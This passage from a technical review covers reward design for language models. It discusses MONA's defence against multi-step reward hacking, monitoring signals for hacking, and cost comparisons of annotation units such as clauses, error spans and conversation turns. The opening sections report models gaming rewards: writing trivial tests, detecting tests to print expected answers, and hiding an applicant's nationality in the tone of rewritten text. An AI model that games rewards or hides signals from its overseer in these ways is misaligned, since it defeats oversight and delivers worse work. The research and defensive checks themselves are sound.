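The hacks so far make step rewards look like a liability. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that they can also remove a whole class of hacks, if each step earns credit only for itself. Their concern is the multi-step hack, in which an early action sets up a later reward and neither would pay off alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because it passes later rewards back to earlier actions. MONA doesn't pass them back. It chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ to maximise

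$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only plans that the overseer already considers good.

In the MONA paper's clearest example, a model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A judge scores whether the tests are valid, but not whether they cover the problem. Suppose thorough tests score 0.95 and the code then passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.90 and the code passes them all. Ordinary training adds the judge's score to the pass rate, so it favours the trivial tests, with a total of 1.90 against 1.55. MONA trains the test-writing step on the judge's score alone, so it favours the thorough tests.

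The experiment compared two training methods that used identical rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. Across ten training runs for each method, ordinary training earned more reward than the other method but produced worse code, as measured by good tests that the model never saw.

In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model never named the nationality, but its decisions still depended on it. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and this difference in tone affected its decision in the second step. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.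 The experiment directly tested, on a very small scale, the safety argument for process labels that Uesato and colleagues had made only by reasoning about incentives.

The protection depends on how the overseer judges. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with rollouts, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the result became the approval score. The hidden signal then returned, because the agent had learned to influence the frozen model instead. Rollout labels have the same weakness, and they are also noisy.

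MONA also leaves every single-step hack in place. The model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected result. "Thank you" would still score 0.99 against an honest step's 0.9, because that comparison involves no later reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, because it gives up good plans that no overseer would have recognised, and because developers can still catch most hacks by monitoring. Their advice to judge the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately is still useful for choosing a unit. If the overseer can still judge it, a larger step leaves fewer ways to spread a hack across several steps.

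### Spans and edits

Evidence of this kind is much scarcer for spans and edits. The studies of them in earlier sections mostly report the final model's quality and don't plot an independent measure against the reward over a long run. The closest evidence is the ablation by Wu and colleagues, in which a policy trained without the relevance reward copied long passages from its sources.

Span rewards add up the same way step rewards do. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used, every relevant and true sentence adds 0.8 to the total, so a policy can gain by adding safe sentences, just as solution B gains by adding safe steps. The relevance model should reduce this gain somewhat, but it was right on only about 70% of sub-sentences. If the reward consisted only of penalties, an empty answer would score best unless a completeness score counted against it. These effects are predicted from the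 formula, not measured.

With edits, the risk depends on how the team uses the pairs. If it trains a reward model on them, a policy could learn to imitate the traces of human writing that the reward model has learned to score highly. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to exploit, though likelihood displacement remains a risk.

### Checks to run before and during training

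A team can test for some predictable hacks before training starts by giving the reward model a blank response, "Thank you", a restated question, a correct first step with nothing after it, and a failed solution followed by a correct solution to a different problem. If any of these scores as well as a good solution, the policy will probably learn to produce it.

A team can test whether the combined reward depends on formatting by splitting every step of a good solution in two, then merging all the steps into one, and comparing the rewards. If the reward does depend on formatting, the team should change the aggregation rule or set the step boundaries with its own program instead of letting the policy choose them.

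During training, the reward itself is the least informative curve, because it rises in successful and hacked runs alike. These measures have given warnings in the experiments above:

| Measure | Warning sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on problems with known answers, or blind human preference | Falls while the reward rises | Cheng and colleagues, step 270 |
| Number of steps per solution | Grows steadily, or drops to one | Rahman and colleagues |
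| Response length and distance from the starting model | Length drops and distance jumps | Gadetsky and colleagues, near iteration 30 |
| Repetition and cut-off responses among answers marked correct | Rises above zero | Cheng and colleagues, step 361 |
| Repeated commands per agent run | Rises above the starting model's level | Wang and colleagues |

Accuracy can be checked during training without being part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues recorded it in runs that trained on process rewards alone, which let them see when the hack began. Where no answer key exists, people can compare a small sample of new responses with those from an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. It also takes little extra work to rephrase some high-scoring responses and score them again. A large drop in score suggests that the policy has learned a style the reward model scores highly.

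Checkpoints need to be frequent, especially early on. Gadetsky and colleagues saved one every 50 iterations, and some of their runs collapsed before the first save, which left no usable model to evaluate. Saving every ten steps for the first hundred would have preserved a working model even if a run collapsed at step 25 or 30. Running more than one random seed also helps, because the onset of hacking varied between runs with identical settings.

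## Testing units against each other on a fixed budget

A team choosing between two units needs to know which improves its model more for the same money. Published results rarely settle this, because most studies use only one unit, with their own annotators, outputs and training methods. A few have applied two units to the same material. Wu and colleagues found that marking one answer took about as long as comparing four answers, and CH-Wang and colleagues found that adding highlights to a comparison took 9% more time. The studies below vary the unit more widely, though several don't report the time for both units.

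### Short clips and single frames

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors compared two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and usually responded within three to five seconds. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment and summed these over the clip. On eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' true reward.

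The robots did much worse when the comparisons used single frames instead of clips, and matching the earlier results would have taken many more comparisons. Each run used 700 artificial labels computed from the true reward, so the test measures how informative each comparison is, but not how long people take to make one or how often they err.

Contractors needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length their time grew in proportion to the clip. Longer clips were more helpful than shorter ones, though less helpful per frame. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length at which time grew in proportion. Shorter clips would have saved little time, because contractors spent most of it working out the situation.

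Text annotation has the same fixed overhead, because an annotator has to read the question and usually the rest of the answer before judging a single sentence.

### Whole summaries and single clauses

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether 120 summaries, each about 200 words long, were faithful to the science-fiction stories or biomedical articles they summarized. Some annotators rated each summary as a whole. Others marked each clause as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three annotators judged each summary under each method.

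Clause labels gave more consistent scores. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. With summarisers that couldn't copy long phrases from the articles, it fell only from 11.7 to 9.3.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and annotators toss a coin for each. Their scores would have a standard deviation of

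$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

This is well below 18.5, even though the scores would be worthless. The real annotators weren't guessing, since Fleiss' kappa on single clauses was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the articles. Both methods also ranked the summarisers in the same order. The clause labels look better here, but a smaller spread alone would not have shown that.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether labelling only some of the clauses would be enough. Scores from a random half of the clauses had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores from all of them, though some correlation was guaranteed because the full set includes that half. The spread between annotators rose by 30–40%, close to the 41% expected from halving the number of independent judgments. For the articles, labelling 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a larger spread than rating the whole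 summary.

Sampling is riskier when errors are rare. If two of 20 clauses are false, a random sample of half the clauses misses both about 24% of the time. Giving each annotator a different sample, as the researchers did, makes it much less likely that they all miss both.

Rating only half of a summary's clauses also saves less than half the time. In a separate test on the stories, the median time was 41 seconds per clause overall but 116 seconds for each of the first five, when annotators were still getting to know a source of about 5,000 words. If we treat these medians as averages, rating half of a 24-clause summary would take about three-quarters as long as rating all of it. Krishna and colleagues didn't report how long whole-summary ratings took, so we can't tell from their study which method gives more reliable scores per hour.

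### Error spans in machine translation

Translation researchers have compared labelling schemes more carefully than most researchers. The most detailed scheme they commonly use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained professionals mark every error and record its severity and category. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors and record their severity but not their category, then score the translation from 0 to 100.

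*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on the same English-to-German translations from WMT23, the 2023 edition of a yearly translation competition. The translations came from 12 systems and a human translator. Ten MQM specialists labelled them in one group, and bilingual speakers or translators labelled them in separate groups.

| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
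| Typical seconds per segment | 49 | 34 |
| Pairs of systems ranked as in the official WMT23 results | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Correlation between annotator groups' scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Planted errors that annotators marked | 76% | 56% |
| Segments with a planted error scored below the original | 78% | 86% |

MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so an MQM segment cost nearly three times as much as an ESA segment. The difference in agreement is less certain because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in different orders, while the two ESA groups worked under the same conditions. When annotators repeated the task two months later, ESA was more consistent by one measure and MQM by another.

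The results on planted errors matter most for a preference dataset. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, ESA annotators usually lowered the score but often left the error unmarked. That is acceptable for ranking systems, but a model trained on the spans would learn that many of these segments were fine. They also found that scores calculated from ESA spans alone ranked systems less well than the annotators' overall scores. A team that collects spans should therefore also ask for an overall score, and plant some errors to measure how many its annotators miss.

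WMT adopted ESA in 2024 (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025), and professional translators used it on nearly 50,000 outputs that year. The 2025 data cover 14 language pairs, but only a few have MQM labels, partly because specialists are scarce. But a cheaper scheme may miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ESA with RATE, a newer scheme with five severity levels, and used highly skilled translators for RATE. The RATE translators found 65% of the errors that ESA annotators had marked, while the ESA annotators found only 52% of the errors that the RATE translators had marked.

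*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) varied how many translations an annotator sees at once, from one to four. Professional translators marked and scored English-to-Japanese translations from ten sources. Showing three translations instead of one reduced the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average disagreement between annotators from 20 to 17 points.

How much this saves depends on which labels the team will use. Annotators completed 45% more segments per hour but marked fewer errors in each (1.5 instead of 1.9), so the number of marked errors per hour rose by only about 15%. Seeing the translations together therefore helps much more with overall scores than with spans.

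Software can also suggest the spans. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), suggestions cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds, with little sign that annotators accepted them uncritically. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a language-model evaluator found error spans as well as experts did, at about a twentieth of their cost. A new pilot should include a labelling model as an option, at least for material on which such models have been tested.

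### Single turns and whole conversations

A conversation can have faults that no single reply shows, such as repetition or contradiction. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested whether judging each turn or the whole conversation was better at telling chatbots apart. They compared BlenderBot3B with three other chatbots that each differed from it in one respect: reply length, model size or training on conversations.

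In one method, workers chatted with two bots at once and chose the better reply at every turn. In another, workers read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. In a third, workers talked to one bot, rated every reply and then rated the conversation. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won when workers judged which bot they preferred. The researchers expected BlenderBot3B to be the better bot, so a higher win rate suggests a more sensitive method.

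| Difference between the bots | Two replies per turn | Two conversations | One bot, each reply | One bot, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Model size | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The two pairwise methods took similar amounts of labour, at 5.7 hours per comparison and question for turns and 6.0 for conversations. Neither method was better in every case. The bot without conversational training often gave replies that made little sense, which workers notice immediately during a chat. Differences in length were clear with both pairwise methods but much less clear when workers saw only one bot.

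The 93% needs some caution because it counts a conversation as a win if BlenderBot3B wins most of turns two to six. Its win rate over those single turns was 82%. Taking a majority raises the percentage but leaves one result per conversation instead of five. Smith and colleagues therefore counted each turn separately when they estimated how much labour a statistically significant result would take. That probably makes the turn-based methods look more efficient than they are, because turns from one conversation share a worker and a topic. The methods also differ in more than the unit, since the workers who chose between replies were taking part in the conversation, while those who chose between conversations read other people's.

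Overall ratings also have a recency bias. The final rating was more closely related to the ratings of later replies than to those of earlier ones, which suggests that workers partly forgot how the conversation began. This is a reason to collect some judgments during long agent runs, where a serious mistake may come early.

### When finer feedback made a worse reward model

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images. Nine people had rated each image for how well it served a purpose, such as being a phone background, and the average of their ratings was the target.

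A coarse reward model learned to predict this target directly. The fine-grained models worked in two stages. They first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or photorealistic and whether its objects matched the prompt. A simple formula then combined the attribute scores:

$$R(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\hat{s}_k(x)\Big)$$

Here $\hat{s}_k(x)$ is the predicted score for attribute $k$, and training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$. Each score applies to the whole image, so the scores resemble a rubric more than a finer unit such as a span. But some span labels also rely on a fixed list, of error types rather than attributes.

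The coarse model predicted people's ratings better than any fine-grained model, even with the same number of images. Its advantage was larger at equal spending because Collins and colleagues assumed that each attribute label cost as much as an overall rating.

They then repeated the comparison with an artificial target. A small decision tree labeled each image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A fine-grained model trained on these three attributes beat the coarse model. Adding the other image attributes hardly helped, and a model trained only on those others did far worse.

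Much of the difference came from knowing the right attributes. A fine-grained model uses only the attributes on its list, so information about anything else people care about is mostly lost. Span labels likewise lose most of the information about what a response leaves out.

A vision-language model supplied the attribute labels in both experiments. The second experiment was also easier because its target was calculated from those labels, while the target in the first came from people, who may have disagreed with the model about what counts as "captivating". The simple formula may also have been too limited. The experiments don't separate these causes, so they don't show that accurate human labels for the right attributes would also have lost.

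The coarse model's advantage disappeared in a blind test on new images. The researchers chose 194 pairs on which the two reward models disagreed strongly and asked three people about each pair. The raters preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time. Accuracy on held-out labels was therefore a poor guide to which images people would prefer.

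The attributes in this test also took different amounts of time to judge. People took 53 seconds to say which image they preferred overall, 56 to judge distortion and 13 to judge which was funnier. The eight image attributes together took 186 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as the overall choice. People were unsure which image was funnier 98.6% of the time, so that question was not worth even the 13 seconds it took.

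### Running a pilot

Which unit works better depends on the annotators, the training method and the faults in the responses, so a team choosing between units, such as whole-response comparisons and sentence labels, should test them before buying a large dataset.

1. **List the faults that matter.** Read perhaps 100 outputs from the current model and write down what makes them worse for users. Ask a few annotators to explain some overall preferences in their own words, and add any reasons that the list lacks. Include a field for omissions and one for anything else, then fix the list before labelling starts.

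2. **Label the same outputs under both units, with separate groups.** Someone who has just marked every error will judge the whole answer differently, which is why ESA asks for the score last. Assign annotators to the groups at random. If there are only a few of them, split the outputs in half and have the groups swap units between halves. Nobody then sees an answer under both units, but each person's speed and strictness affect both.

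3. **Log the time.** Record training, reading, labelling and corrections, and subtract breaks. Medians are useful for comparing typical tasks because one long break can distort an average. For the budget, use total paid hours, since slow items cost money too.

4. **Measure agreement on the unit that will be trained on.** If annotators highlight freely but the reward model learns from sentences, convert the highlights to sentence labels first. If the model will learn from the spans themselves, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends adding Krippendorff's unitized alpha, a chance-corrected measure that also takes the boundaries into account.

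5. **Train small models at equal spending.** The shared outputs are enough for steps 3 and 4, but the cheaper unit should get more outputs from the same pool until both have used the same money. Train at a quarter, half and all of the budget, with several random seeds. If the curves cross, the best unit for the pilot may not be the best for the full purchase.

6. **Judge the results blind, on whole outputs.** People who didn't label the training data should compare complete answers to new prompts, in random order and with ties allowed. If one model truly wins 60% of the untied comparisons, the team needs about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it wins 55%, the number rises to about 780. With 45% ties, as in QA-Feedback, that means more than 1,400 prompts.

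The last step is expensive, so a small pilot can detect only a large difference. If the models perform too similarly to tell apart, the team can choose the unit that is easier to collect.

### One budget worked through

The following figures are invented. A team has 6,000 dollars and pays annotators 20 dollars an hour, which buys 300 hours, or 1,080,000 seconds. It is considering three designs:

- a comparison of two answers
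- a label for each of the eight sentences in an answer
- labels for two sentences picked at random from an answer

An annotator needs 120 seconds to read the question and one answer, plus 30 seconds to check each sentence. A comparison takes 150 seconds because the annotator reads two answers but doesn't check every claim. In all three designs, a second person repeats one item in five, which adds 20% to the annotation time and produces no extra training labels. The team discards 20% of the comparisons, mostly near-ties, and 10% of the answers with sentence labels.

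If $B$ is the budget in seconds, $s$ the seconds per item, $q$ the share labelled twice, $m$ the labels per item and $d$ the share discarded, the number of usable labels is

$$n = \frac{B}{s(1+q)} \times m(1-d)$$

| | Comparison | All eight sentences | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per item | 150 | 360 | 180 |
| Items labelled | 6,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Labels per item | 1 | 8 | 2 |
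| Share discarded | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Usable labels | 4,800 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Cost per usable label | $1.25 | $0.33 | $0.67 |

Labelling every sentence yields by far the most labels for the budget, but the eight labels come from one answer. If the model misunderstood the question, several sentences may be wrong for the same reason, and the later labels then add less information than the first. The same applies to PRM800K, where one search for an error can yield many labels.

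### Correcting for labels from the same response

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two labels from the same answer, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. The effective number of labels, meaning the number of unrelated labels that would be equally informative, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

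With eight labels per answer and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 4.5, so the 18,000 labels count as 4,000. The ranking of the designs changes as the correlation rises:

| Correlation within an answer | Comparison | All eight sentences | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 10,588 | 8,182 |
| 0.2 | 4,800 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

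At 0.5, labelling every sentence drops from first place to last. The comparisons keep their full value because each uses a different prompt. Comparisons taken from a single ranking, as in InstructGPT, would also need a correction.

The pilot data can supply the correlation. Suppose 20% of sentences are faulty. If the faults were unrelated, the share of faulty sentences would vary between eight-sentence answers with a standard deviation of

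$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{8}} \approx 0.14$$

If the observed standard deviation is 0.30, the variance is 4.5 times what unrelated labels would give. Setting $1 + 7\rho = 4.5$ gives a correlation of 0.5.

The best number of sentences to label per answer also follows from the correlation. If reading takes $F$ seconds and each label $u$ seconds, the number of effective labels per hour is highest at

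$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{F}{u}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If annotators spend 120 seconds reading and then 30 seconds on each sentence they label, the best number of labels per answer is six when the correlation between labels in the same answer is 0.1, four when it is 0.2 and two when it is 0.5. The best number is higher for long source documents because they take more time to read.

These formulas are exact for estimating an average, such as the share of false sentences, but only a rough guide for training a reward model. A sentence next to a similar one may teach the model something new, such as which of the two contains the error. The table also treats one comparison as equal to one sentence label, although they record different things. If a comparison taught the model as much as two sentence labels, the comparisons would count as 9,600 labels and would rank first at a correlation of 0.2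 or 0.5. Only the trained models in step 5 can show how many sentence labels it takes to match one comparison.

### What can make the comparison misleading

Several of the studies above contain direct evidence of how much other factors can change the results:

| Confound | Evidence | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotators | Two groups using ESA marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment; two using MQM marked 0.53 and 3.37 | Assign people to units at random |
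| Different crowd and material | The same contrastive protocol, with one translation on screen, took 167 seconds per segment in one campaign and 78 in another | Draw both from the same pools |
| Better instructions | A clearer guide, tutorial and scale cut ESA disagreement from 15.9 to 13.4 points without a change of unit | Test and revise both guides equally |
| Practice | Clauses took much longer at the start of a summary | Randomise the order |
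| Day of collection | Ratings of single chatbots in Smith and colleagues' study depended heavily on the day | Run both units at the same time |
| Source of the labels | Collins and colleagues used people for overall ratings and a model for attributes | Use the same source for both |

Results from two groups of annotators using the same scheme can differ more than results from two different schemes. A study with one group per unit can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the unit, however many items the groups label.

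Because filtering raises agreement, the team should compare the two units before it filters either, and charge the discarded labels to the budget.

The training method may suit one unit better than the other, for example if the team has spent months tuning a reward model for whole-response comparisons and an afternoon tuning one for sentences. Both units should get the same number of trial runs, and the team shouldn't use the final test to choose checkpoints. If one unit makes extra training possible, such as imitating edited answers, the other should get a comparable training stage.
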